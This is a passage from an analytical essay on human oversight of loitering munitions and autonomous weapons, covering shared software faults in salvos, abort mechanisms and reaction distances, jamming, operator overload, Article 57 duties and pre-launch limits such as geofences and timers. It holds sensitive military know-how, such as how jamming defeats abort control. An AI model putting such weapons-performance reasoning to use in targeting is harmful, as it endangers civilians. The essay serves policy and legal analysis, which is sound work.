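If each drone had a 10 percent chance of success, a force would need 27 drones in one salvo to match the 93.75 percent of the earlier example. If it sent them one at a time and stopped at the first success, it would use between nine and ten on average. But every gun crew along the route can concentrate on a drone that arrives alone, so its chance would probably be well below 10 percent. In Euromaidan Press' *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributes Russia's improved hit rate partly to larger launches, which saturate the defences. One Russian wave contained 426 Shahed-type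 drones, and a combined attack on 9 July 2025 contained 728 drones, decoys and missiles. Forces that attack this way have a sound military reason not to check the result of each strike before launching the next.

### Twenty munitions with the same fault

Most long-range salvos fly to places that people have chosen, so any error in the list of targets is a human one. Salvos of weapons that search for their own targets add the risk of a software error. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every copy. People make mistakes too, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one.

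Humans are not especially good at identifying targets. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, girls cutting grass with sickles were mistaken for men with weapons. Scharre's contrast is strongest for individual misjudgements of this kind and weaker when many crews rely on the same bad map or intelligence report, because those crews then share a fault even though no software is involved.

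Suppose that 20 searching munitions have the same software error, and that each will attack a wrong target. If the crew launches them together, there will be 20 wrong strikes. If the crew instead waits for each one to strike before launching the next, suppose there is a 50 percent chance each time that somebody notices the error before the next launch. The first strike always happens, the second happens half the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on. Extending the series from the four-round example to 20 terms gives an average of just under two wrong strikes.

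The average number of wrong strikes depends heavily on the chance that the crew notices the error. At 10 percent, the average is nearly nine. At zero it is 20, the same as for a single salvo, so spacing out the launches achieves nothing if nobody examines the results. If the crew sends one munition ahead, looks once with a 50 percent chance of spotting the error, and launches the other 19 if it misses the error, the average falls from 20 to 10.5. If it launches in batches of five, and each wrong strike has its own 50 percent chance of revealing the error, the average is a little over five, because the crew will almost certainly notice the error after the first batch.

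Long flights make it harder to correct errors between launches. If each Harpy searched for 2.7 hours, a crew that launched one every ten minutes could have sent 17 before the first one struck. Scharre warns that operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Launching 20 one at a time and waiting for each to finish could take as long as 54 hours, a delay few commanders in a battle would accept. The number of weapons at risk from an undiscovered fault is roughly the launch rate multiplied by the time from launch to a usable damage report.

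A software fault disrupted a coordinated attack in the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, which tested small glide bombs that share data and divide targets among themselves. The bombs are single-use, though they don't loiter. In the first test, two of them detected a GPS jammer. Their software applied preloaded rules of engagement, ranked the jammer below other targets, and selected the two highest-priority ones. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, an improper software load then kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. The bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. They did no unintended damage because somebody had decided beforehand where they should go if they received no valid update. A fault in recognising targets would have been worse, because the bombs would have had what looked like a valid update and would not have diverted to the fail-safe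 location.

The second test used four bombs, which could respond to changes without real-time human intervention, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*. The bombs assigned themselves to several targets and synchronised their strikes, according to MilitaryLeak's *US Air Force Research Laboratory Completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb* (2021). Simultaneous impacts deny defenders time to react, but they also prevent the attackers from learning from the first impact before the other bombs hit. The final test is more encouraging for oversight because its six bombs accepted the programme's first in-flight target update, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*.

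Coordination can also make a fault easier to trace. Shield AI (2026) describes a test in which its software gave each of several drones a separate search area, kept them in contact with one another, routed them around a no-fly zone, and landed them afterwards. This is the manufacturer's account, and the test was a search, not a strike. But if armed drones kept to separate areas, anyone who found an unexplained crater would at least know which drone to investigate.

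### One warhead or a full magazine

One advantage missing from the argument is that a weapon destroyed in its first strike cannot repeat a mistake. Scharre compares a Harpy with a hypothetical reusable drone that hunts radars without human approval and uses the same faulty targeting software. The Harpy can attack at most one wrong target, while the drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles, on a flight that might last 8 to 24 hours. The reusable drone therefore has the greater "damage potential", Scharre's term for the harm a system could do before a person can correct it.

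He adds that nobody can send a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot come back. Launching one amounts to a decision to use lethal force, even if the crew doesn't know which radar it will hit. Commanders might, however, send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. If that drone selects its own targets, they may also have delegated the decision to start hostilities.

Having only one warhead limits the harm each munition can do, but a crew can launch many munitions. Twenty faulty Harpies launched together can hit as many wrong targets as one faulty drone with 20 missiles. Scharre therefore tells militaries to consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of the same type operating at once. Low prices make the problem worse, because a force that can afford a few expensive drones may be able to afford thousands of cheap munitions.

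The 20-munition example works the same way for a reusable drone. If the drone fires 20 missiles in one sortie with nobody watching, the fault produces 20 wrong strikes. If somebody has to approve each missile and has a 50 percent chance of noticing the error after each strike, the fault produces about two. The timing of attacks therefore matters more than whether the airframe survives, provided that somebody checks the results between attacks. Reuse can still help or hinder correction indirectly. A surviving drone may supply the pictures that reveal the error, but a crew must decide separately to launch each single-use munition, which gives the crew a natural point to stop.

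### Strikes on people who come to help

A second strike can also do new harm. In a double-tap strike, the attacker hits the same place again after rescuers have arrived. Truth Hounds, an organisation that documents war crimes, investigated attacks on emergency responders in Ukraine in *Calculated Harm* (2026), which devotes part of a chapter to double-tap strikes. Its follow-up, *Armed Attacks Resulting in Harm to Emergency Responders in Ukraine* (2026), extends the data to May 2026. According to the follow-up, the original investigation highlighted both the prevalence of these strikes and the growing role of drones.

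Ukraine's State Emergency Service counted 111 responders killed and 550 injured, according to Moroziuk in *Russian attacks on Ukrainian first responders rise, follow sustained pattern, report finds*. That count is well above the number Truth Hounds could establish from open sources. Neither count is limited to drone strikes or to double taps. On 5 May 2026, Russian forces struck parts of Zaporizhzhia where police, rescuers and medical teams were already at work.

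An outside observer can find it hard to tell a deliberate attack on rescuers from an attempt to finish off a damaged target, because in both cases a second munition arrives at the same place some minutes after the first. The difference is in what the crew saw and intended. IHL protects medical personnel, and wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, so a crew that had good grounds for its first strike needs to reassess the scene before striking again.

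Waiting for a better damage assessment makes that judgement harder, because the delay that lets smoke clear also gives people time to reach the wounded. In the four-round example, the crew lost a fifth of a round by mistaking a wreck for a live tank, but once rescuers are pulling survivors from the wreck, that becomes the more dangerous assessment error. A reconnaissance drone can show the crew that rescuers have arrived. A searching munition with no data link, sent back to the same area, has only its target profile, and a profile based on engine heat and vehicle shape might also match a fire engine.

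## Approving, watching and calling off a strike

When a munition has a working data link, a person can look at the target before the warhead explodes and call off the attack if something is wrong. If that control is good enough, the argument's fourth premise, that oversight requires assessment and correction, is much weaker. The quality of the control depends mostly on how late the operator can intervene and whether the link lasts that long.

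### From launch to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harop after the radar-hunting Harpy and added a camera. Bode and Watts identify four points at which the Harop's operator has some control. The operator chooses the area where the munition will loiter and can redirect it during the flight. Before an attack, the operator checks the target on the video feed and decides whether to strike. The operator can still abort after the dive begins. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, lists an endurance of nine hours, so an operator may have hours to study an area before deciding.

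Operators usually don't steer these munitions by hand. On the Switchblade 300, the operator taps a target on a tablet and the onboard computer guides the aircraft to it, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* (2024). Automatic guidance lets the operator pay more attention to whatever is near the target, but it also means the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The operator is therefore "in the loop" when approving the strike but only "on the loop" once the dive starts.

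Manufacturers are often vague about whether the operator or the software identifies the target. IAI's brochure lists a "man-in-the-loop attack", but it also describes the munition as locating and identifying targets in a designated area without prior intelligence. The software may propose targets for the operator to confirm, or it may only point the camera while the operator searches. An operator who has to find a tank in the picture makes a more independent judgement than one who sees a box on the screen labelled "tank".

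### How a munition breaks off an attack

As a guided bomb falls, the area it can reach shrinks, so an operator soon can't steer it well clear of the target. AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* describes a small winged, propeller-driven aircraft that can pull out of its dive and climb away. While the aircraft homes on the target, its processor keeps checking for a signal to stop. If the signal arrives, the aircraft increases power, pulls up, and returns to its search pattern or to a stored "commit point", a position from which its camera should be able to see the target again. The operator can then attack the same target, pick another, or keep watching.

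In some versions of the design, the signal must arrive at least two seconds before the aircraft's closest approach to the target. That conflicts with the company's publicity for the larger Switchblade 600. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), operators can abort "at any time" if they see non-combatants near the target. The patent is more believable on this point because no winged aircraft can turn away instantly. However, the patent describes a design, not a test result.

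The patent also describes starting an attack run just to get a closer look. Small munitions carry cameras with little or no zoom, so an operator watching from a distance may pick out a building but not a particular vehicle. Flying towards the vehicle gives a better picture, and the operator can then break off the run. But under the patent's logic, the munition keeps homing until it receives a command to stop. If the link failed during such a run, the munition might strike a target that nobody had approved, unless the designers had added a separate safeguard.

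The onboard software can also break off an attack by itself when the camera image changes abruptly, for example because a helicopter crosses the view or smoke hides the target. This mainly prevents attacks on targets the camera no longer shows. A child walking slowly into the edge of the frame might change too few pixels to trigger an abort.

US Marines tested the abort function of another munition, the Hero-400EC, off southern California. In The War Zone's *Flying A Suicide Drone From The Back Of A Marine Corps UH-1*, Captain Michael Ayala describes controlling it from a laptop in a hovering helicopter. He locked it on to floating hulks and metal containers, started a series of attacks and aborted each one before impact. Troops in small boats then took control and did the same with targets on land. They also tracked a moving vehicle, then sent the munition to a planned ditch point, where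 it came down by parachute for reuse.

The trial shows that the abort mechanism works and that control can pass between crews. It provides little evidence of how well operators would use the mechanism in combat, because the Marines knew before each run that they would abort it. Nobody had to notice something unexpected and change their mind.

What happens to the munition after an abort varies by model. The Harop can go back to loitering, AIN (2009) reported when the aircraft was new. The Hero-120 can also return to loitering, or fly back for a parachute landing if it has enough battery left, according to *UVision Hero-120*. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer Harpy, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it can't find its main target. Ditching avoids an unapproved strike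 but may leave a live warhead on the ground.

Radar-hunting munitions can also abort a strike without an operator's command. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang reportedly breaks off its attack if the target radar switches off, then circles in case the radar comes back on. This does not protect civilians near a radar that keeps transmitting.

### The last 325 metres

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a munition dives at 50 metres per second. The link adds 0.5 seconds of delay, the operator takes three seconds to recognise a problem and decide, and the munition takes another three to turn away. The munition travels 325 metres in those 6.5 seconds, so if a problem first appears when it is closer than that to its target, the operator cannot stop the strike in time.

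The speed is realistic. Army Technology's *Switchblade Tactical Missile System* gives the Switchblade 600 a dash speed of 185 kilometres per hour, or about 51 metres per second. AeroVironment's datasheet gives the Switchblade 300 a top speed of 45 metres per second and a loitering speed of 28.

A half-second delay in exchanging pictures and commands is long for a short radio link but about right for a link through a geostationary satellite. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured a video delay of 48 milliseconds with an FPV camera and goggles. The same set-up sent commands 30 times a second, so a command might wait another 33 milliseconds, making the total delay roughly 0.1 seconds. A geostationary satellite orbits some 36,000 kilometres up, and the picture and the command must each travel up to it and back down, which takes about 0.48 seconds in total at the speed of light.

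The three seconds for recognising and deciding are the hardest to check. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021) measured an average of 220 milliseconds between a shift of gaze and the matching steering command in 21 experienced pilots, but they were flying through gates they expected. An operator who has to work out whether a shape beside a truck is a soldier or a farmer needs longer, and how much longer depends on the image.

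Turning away takes longer from a steeper dive. AeroVironment's patent gives a manoeuvre margin of about 2 to 2.5 times gravity at the last possible point of abort. The flight path bends upwards at (*n* − cos *θ*)*g*/*v* radians per second, where *n* is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, *θ* the dive angle, *g* gravity and *v* the speed. At 50 metres per second, levelling out takes 1.7 to 2.6 seconds from a 30-degree dive and 3.2 to 4.6 seconds from a 60-degree dive. The illustrative three seconds is therefore more than enough for a shallow attack but too short for a steep one.

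| Case | Speed | Link delay | Recognise and decide | Turn away | Total time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative inputs | 50 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 6.5 s | 325 m |
| Short radio link, two-second turn | 50 m/s | 0.1 s | 3 s | 2 s | 5.1 s | 255 m |
| As above, with a racing pilot's reflex | 50 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.22 s | 2 s | 2.3 s | 116 m |
| Illustrative inputs at loitering speed | 28 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 6.5 s | 182 m |
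| Operator looks elsewhere for five seconds | 50 m/s | 0.5 s | 8 s | 3 s | 11.5 s | 575 m |

Even reacting by reflex, which is faster than anyone could make a real decision, the operator cannot prevent the strike over the last 100-plus metres. The operator might gain about a second by giving up on saving the aircraft. A sideways acceleration of twice gravity moves it about 10 metres in one second and 39 metres in two. That may be enough to miss a bus, but the warhead will still land close by.

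In the 6.5 seconds between the last moment for an abort and impact, a person walking covers about 10 metres and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 90. At a range of 325 metres, a camera with a 20-degree field of view shows a strip about 115 metres wide, or 57 metres on each side of the target. A car that is outside the picture at the last moment for an abort could therefore be beside the target at impact. To rule this out, the operator has to check the surrounding roads before the dive or have someone else watch them through a second drone.

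### What manufacturers advertise

It is much easier to find out which munitions have an abort function than how often anyone uses it. Bode and Watts compared 24 loitering munitions from ten countries: eight from Israel, four from the United States, two each from China, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey, and one each from Australia, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They chose models from both leading and newer producers, as well as models that had seen combat, and included a few that never entered service. They left out the Shahed-136 because they had too little information about its automation and doubted that it was a loitering munition.

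The researchers collected public documents, starting with manufacturers' brochures and defence ministry material, then moving to news reports, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with sources on the Chinese and Russian models. The researchers recorded each source's claims about navigation, targeting and human control.

Most of the manufacturers advertise a human in the loop, and most of the 24 models have an abort function, according to their makers or other sources. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation, and at least eight seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that real-time human control over targeting is a widely accepted principle, but that the munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without it.

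Bode and Watts acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because companies may emphasise autonomy to customers and downplay it to the United Nations. Even an accurate brochure doesn't include the rules of engagement, which determine whether a unit switches a function on. In the accompanying catalogue, Watts and Bode call the entries "indicative" and mark gaps with "No Data Available". They had not used the weapons or watched anyone test them.

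The sample is also not random, so the finding about "most" models can't be generalized to all loitering munitions, let alone to all strikes. A model with two prototypes counts as much as one that armies use every day, and the sample doesn't include the FPV drones that Ukraine and Russia launch by the million. The study is good evidence of what manufacturers think their customers and governments want to hear, but weaker evidence of what operators do.

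### Jamming, cables and terminal guidance

A jammer drowns out a radio receiver with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. Jamming satellite navigation makes it harder for a munition to determine its position, while jamming the data link cuts off the operator. IAI claims that the Harop is immune to satellite navigation jamming, but this does not guarantee that its data link is protected. To counter jamming, AeroVironment's Switchblade uses a data link that hops between frequencies, so a jammer has to cover more of them.

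A drone's command link and video link can fail separately. Suppose a drone is 500 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its operator, and the jammer and operator transmit with equal power. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times stronger than the operator's. The drone's video may still get through, because the receiver is 10 kilometres from the jammer. The operator could then watch a strike without being able to stop it. Directional antennas change these numbers, but commands are often more exposed to jamming than video because the drone is flying towards the enemy's jammers.

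Russian and Ukrainian crews use fibre-optic drones, whose glass thread carries both the video and the commands. A signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 20 kilometres of fibre, so almost all the delay comes from the camera, the electronics and the screen. As long as the thread holds, the operator can see the target and abort until the drone is too close to turn. But the spool adds weight, and the thread can catch on trees or buildings. A drone that turns back also has to avoid the thread it has already laid.

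The alternative is to let software finish the attack. The operator marks a target in the video, and a program follows it from frame to frame and steers the weapon towards it, even if the link drops. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief described fully autonomous weapons as still rare in Ukraine. Most systems there kept an operator in or on the loop and used autonomy for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions, but not for choosing targets.

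With this kind of terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, unlike with a searching munition. But they can change that choice only until the link fails, rather than until a few seconds before impact. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link a kilometre from the target, it flies for another 33 seconds with nobody able to call it off. In that time, a car can drive more than 450 metres or a soldier can surrender. The tracking program may also switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one that passes in front of it.

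Designers have to decide what the munition does when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off the attack, the operator never loses control of a strike, but the enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming the link. If it continues, jamming no longer protects the target, but nobody can correct a mistake. The military case for continuing is strongest where jamming is heaviest. Relying on the operator's ability to abort is therefore a poor general rule, because that ability is most likely to fail on the most heavily defended parts of the front.

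### Operators with too much to watch

A good link is of little use if the operator isn't looking at the screen. According to Bode and Watts, the Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If the operator checks ten video feeds in turn for three seconds each, a civilian who appears just after the operator has moved on could go unnoticed for 27 seconds. A munition flying at 50 metres per second would cover 1,350 metres in that time. An operator can manage ten munitions while they only circle, but may not be able to manage even two that dive at the same time.

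Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there are reasons to doubt it. An operator who has confirmed 50 correct suggestions may barely look at the next one. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" the recommendations of Avengers, the Ukrainian target-spotting software, although officials insist that the software only filters targets for people to judge.

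Reviewing each target is hard because targets arrive in bursts and move away within minutes, and the units that must deal with them are short of staff. The Cipher Brief reports frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some at 30 percent. The volume of targets alone would be manageable. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of the 12,000 detections that Avengers can make in a week, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each, which an army as large as Ukraine's could find.

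Air defence systems have a longer record than loitering munitions. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes operators who have little to do for long periods and then only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. She argues that such problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The comparison is imperfect because an air defence crew may believe that a missile is about to hit it, while the operator of a circling munition can usually wait another orbit. The two cases become more alike as one person supervises more munitions, or as the batteries run down.

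Moving operators away from the front would make them safer and would probably improve their judgement. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants the drones to be fully autonomous. An operator in a distant office has less reason to rush than one in a trench that enemy drones are searching for, but the longer connection adds delay and can fail in more places.

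### Battery life and wasted weapons

Battery life limits how long an operator can take to decide on a strike. The Switchblade 300 flies for a little over 20 minutes and has a maximum range of 30 kilometres with an extended antenna. Flying that far at its loitering speed takes nearly 18 minutes, so the operator would have only a few minutes to find the target, check it and strike. At 10 kilometres, the operator has about 14 minutes left, which is consistent with the 10 to 15 minutes of loitering time given in AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20*. Each aborted strike uses up some of that time.

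The operator may also be reluctant to waste the weapon. A reusable drone that finds no good target can fly home with its missiles, and its crew can use them another day. An operator whose single-use munition has two minutes of battery left can either attack a doubtful target or let the munition crash. Holding fire won't recover its price, perhaps $50,000 for a Switchblade. The operator may then decide to hit a truck that didn't seem worth attacking earlier in the flight.

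The argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show that operators act on them. The pressure to strike should be weak for FPV drones, which cost as little as $400 according to The Cipher Brief, although the operator may have risked a great deal to launch one. A parachute lets the operator recover a weapon after holding fire, but only if it has enough battery left for the return flight, which leaves less time to search. Armies could settle much of the question by publishing how often operators abort and how much battery remained when they chose to strike. The concern would be justified if attacks on doubtful targets clustered in the last two minutes of flight.

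Striking with a munition that is about to crash avoids wasting it, but that is not a military advantage gained from hitting the target, so it can't legally count in the proportionality judgement.

### The duties to verify and to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The rule therefore requires more of some operators than of others. A gunner whose target is out of sight has to rely on reports, but an operator whose weapon has ten minutes of battery left can have it circle again or fly closer. If the picture is unclear and the operator can easily take a second look, it is hard to argue that doing so wasn't feasible.

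The same article words the duty to cancel differently: "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the attack would probably cause excessive civilian harm. The sentence doesn't specify who must act or include the word "feasible". The International Committee of the Red Cross added that word in its 2005 study of customary law, which says each party must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. Customary law matters for states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

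While the link works, the rule is fairly simple to apply. An operator who sees children beside the target must abort if the expected harm would be excessive and there is still time, as there would be with ten seconds left but not with one. Lawyers disagree about what the rule requires once the link is lost.

On the narrow reading, the duty to cancel a strike applies only if a reason to do so becomes apparent to someone who can still act. It therefore doesn't apply when nobody can see the target or reach the munition. Supporters of this reading can point to artillery shells, which the treaty's drafters didn't ban. With shells, the attacker had to verify the target and judge the likely harm before firing.

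The broader reading addresses the worry that an attacker could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that sends nothing back. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If a crew can choose between a munition with a cable and one without, and civilians are likely to pass the target, this rule may oblige it to use the one with the cable. It may also oblige the crew to program the munition to break off the attack if the link drops.

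The narrow reading seems right for a shell that flies for 30 seconds towards a known position. It is less convincing for a munition that flies for an hour, because much more can change after launch and designers could have given someone the means to respond. But the broader reading doesn't ban attacks without a link, since the choice between weapons matters only when the crew has a feasible alternative that would spare civilians.

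A jammed command link is a difficult case for both sides when the operator can still see the video feed. Suppose an ambulance pulls up beside the target, making it apparent that the attack should stop. The operator presses abort, but the munition never receives the command. The operator has done everything feasible, so whether anyone broke the law depends on the earlier decisions to launch the munition into known jamming beside a busy road and to set it to continue if it lost the link.

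## Limits set before launch when no one can intervene

A crew cannot abort an attack by a munition that searches without a data link, so people have to exercise all their control before launch. They can restrict what the munition attacks, where it searches, how long it flies and at what hours it may strike. They can also decide what happens to the warhead if the munition finds no target. These restrictions depend on the munition's own sensors, clock and software, and they can fail while nobody is monitoring it.

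### Radar signals and camera images

Of these limits, only the target profile distinguishes a tank from a bus beside it. How well it does so depends on what the seeker measures.

The radar-hunting Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A seeker like the Harpy's measures properties of a radar's pulses, such as their frequency, length and spacing. Software compares the measurements with a stored list of enemy radar types, and the antenna gives the direction of the source.

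A target profile based on radar pulses is fairly safe, because hardly any civilian object transmits like the tracking radar of a missile battery. But some long-range radars serve both air defence and civil air traffic, and two opposing armies may own the same model. The pulses also carry no information about what stands next to the antenna, so a radar on a hospital roof matches the profile as well as one in an empty field. The enemy can also switch its radars off, or lure the munition away with a cheap transmitter that copies their pulses.

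A camera has to distinguish vehicles by their appearance, which is harder. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish company Scaleout Systems describes how it built a camera-based recognition system for a small drone. For each object it detects in a camera frame, a neural network outputs the object's type, a box around it and a confidence score. The test targets were a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Designers can require a minimum score before the drone acts. A higher minimum reduces false matches but makes the drone miss more real targets. An identification with a high score can still be wrong, particularly if the object is unlike anything in the training pictures.

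The drone has no distance sensor, so the software calculates distance by multiplying the object's real length by the camera's focal length and dividing by the object's length in the image. It takes the real length from the vehicle type it has assigned, so a misidentified vehicle also gets a wrong position. If the software mistakes a 4.5-metre car 200 metres away for a seven-metre command vehicle, it places the car at 311 metres. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent for single frames, and says that averaging over many frames brought the estimate within one or two metres of the target's true position. Averaging removes random jitter, but it does not remove an error that is the same in every frame, such as one caused by using the wrong length.

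Camera recognition also gets worse when conditions change. Scaleout warns that camouflage, arctic surroundings and new types of target degrade a model, and fog caused trouble in its own tests. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert works poorly in a city. His remedy is to retrain the model on field data and send out new versions, possibly several in one day. This may well reduce errors, but a commander who studied the software's performance in the morning could launch a munition with a different target profile in the afternoon, unless the unit locks the version beforehand.

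Profiles of people are the least reliable. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out that a person can change from a lawful target to a protected person depending on context and conduct. A soldier who surrenders still has the same shape and body heat. The problem is milder for vehicles, though a tank also looks much the same after its crew has surrendered.

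### A box on the map

A search area is usually a software fence, a list of coordinates that the autopilot compares with the munition's estimated position. Near the edge, the autopilot turns the munition back. Designers need a separate check on the target's position, because a munition inside the fence can detect vehicles outside it.

A geofence is only as accurate as the munition's navigation. If satellite signals are jammed, the munition has to rely on inertial sensors, whose error grows during the flight. False satellite signals can shift its estimated position without any sign of a fault. If the munition is searching a box two kilometres square, an error of 500 metres to one side would put a quarter of the ground it searches outside the area the commander approved. Planners can allow for this by shrinking the box, but a 500-metre margin on every side leaves a square one kilometre wide,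 with a quarter of the original area.

Some weapons can physically search only a small area. BONUS, an artillery shell made in Sweden and France, releases two submunitions that each seek their own target, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*. Shephard Media's *Sweden orders Bofors 155mm BONUS munitions* puts their search footprint at up to 32,000 square metres, roughly a circle with a radius of 100 metres. The submunitions search as they fall, so a software fault can't keep them in the air or send them to the next town.

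The two-kilometre box has 125 times the area of that footprint. If 50 civilian vehicles were spread evenly over the box, a BONUS footprint inside it would contain an average of 0.4 vehicles. The gunner still has to choose the right place but has much less ground to check.

### Flight time and permitted hours

A timer can end the search before the fuel or battery runs out. This matters because the commander's knowledge of the area gets older throughout the flight. If a munition flies at 100 kilometres per hour to a search area 50 kilometres away, that knowledge is at least half an hour old when the munition arrives.

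Suppose a reconnaissance crew counts five civilian vehicles in the search area just before the search begins, and three more drive in every minute. After 15 minutes, 45 new vehicles have entered. Over the Harpy's 2.7 hours, 486 would enter, though a radar seeker would ignore them. Shortening the search or shrinking the area reduces the number of civilian vehicles that a munition with a camera encounters.

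Permitted hours restrict the time of day instead. Planners might allow strikes only between two and four in the morning, when a curfew keeps the roads nearly empty. The munition needs a clock and a rule that blocks attacks at other times. The clock is unlikely to fail, but someone may enter local time where the software expects universal time, which in Ukraine would shift the window by two or three hours. Ambulances still drive during curfews, and families may flee at night. In the dark the munition needs a thermal camera, which may not show the painted emblem on an ambulance. If a ceasefire begins at three, no one can call off a munition launched at half past two.

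### When the search finds nothing

A munition that reaches its time limit still carries an explosive charge. It can blow itself up, ditch at a place the crew chose, or disable its fuze, for example by draining the fuze's firing battery. Designers also commonly put a barrier in the fuze that keeps the detonator from setting off the main charge until the weapon arms. If the munition arms only after it has found a match for its target, a crash during the search is less likely to cause an explosion.

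Self-destruction leaves no intact warhead for a child to find or an enemy to reuse, but it scatters fragments over whatever is underneath. Planners therefore need to choose an empty place for it, and the munition has to reach that place. A munition that disarms itself avoids the blast but still leaves explosives on the ground, and people who find it can't tell by looking whether the fuze still works.

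Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. Suppose 400 of 1,000 munitions find no target and self-destruction works 98 percent of the time. Eight live warheads would be left behind, and without a communications link the crews wouldn't know which flights they came from. Self-destruction also complicates damage assessment, because from a distance the explosion may look like a strike.

Software applies the same threshold at the end of the search as at the beginning, unless someone programs it to become less strict. This is an advantage over an operator who may lower the threshold when the weapon has two minutes of battery left, out of reluctance to waste it.

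### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026, a drone on a snow-covered test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, selected a vehicle by itself and dropped an explosive on it. The test was part of Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a programme led by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition. Scaleout supplied the onboard software.

People set the mission's parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and completed the mission in under 320 seconds. The software detected several objects, estimated their positions and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* attributes the ranking to mission requirements combined with data from the surroundings. People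 had therefore decided what kinds of object mattered before the software chose a particular one.

TechRadar reports that a pilot was on standby and the connection stayed up throughout the test, but nobody intervened. The test is good evidence that software can finish such an attack without help. Because the pilot could have stopped the attack, the test is weaker evidence about a munition that nobody can stop.

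The drone also dropped its explosive and didn't have to destroy itself, so the flight tested software for a single-use weapon on a reusable platform. It didn't demonstrate that the software could keep a target in view during a dive, as a single-use munition must, while its image grows rapidly and the aircraft accelerates.

Scaleout advertises the demonstration on its home page, but BAE Systems Bofors' release presents a three-day event with around 20 startups and technology companies and, according to TechRadar, doesn't mention the strike. Scaleout's engineering article describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga at −18 degrees Celsius, with no operator in the loop during the pursuit. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test from the ALMA flight, and the listed targets differ, so the measurements in Scaleout's article may not apply to ALMA.

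The engineering article shows how much a commander may leave to the software after launch. Scaleout continuously scores detected objects, and the drone can switch to a higher-ranking object that appears during the mission. If the chosen target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking until it detects the target with enough confidence to resume the pursuit. The software stores the time of the last sighting, so designers could limit how long the drone pursues a hidden target.

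That time limit would have to be short, because a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in a circle of over half a square kilometre after 30 seconds, and a similar vehicle could be in the same circle.

Scaleout reports position errors and processing times but no rate of mistaken identity. That rate is the most important missing number for anyone deciding whether to launch such a weapon near civilians.

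### One target and fifty civilian vehicles

A small error rate per vehicle can produce a large one per launch. Suppose a search area contains one real target, which the software recognises 90 percent of the time, and 50 civilian vehicles, each of which it mistakes for the target 2 percent of the time. The munition encounters them in random order and strikes the first one the software identifies as the target.

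The munition hits the real target only if the software recognises it and has not already matched a civilian vehicle. If the munition encounters *k* civilian vehicles first, the probability of a correct hit is 0.9 × 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>. Every value of *k* from 0 to 50 is equally likely, and the average of 0.98<sup>*k*</sup> is about 0.63, so the munition hits the real target about 57 percent of the time. The probability that it finds no match is 0.1 × 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 3.6 percent. In the remaining 40 percent of launches, it hits a civilian vehicle.

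With only five civilian vehicles in the box, the same calculation gives a 5 percent chance of hitting one. The table adds some variations.

| Contents of the box | Hits the target | Hits a civilian vehicle | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, 50 civilian vehicles | 57% | 40% | 4% |
| One target, 5 civilian vehicles | 86% | 5% | 9% |
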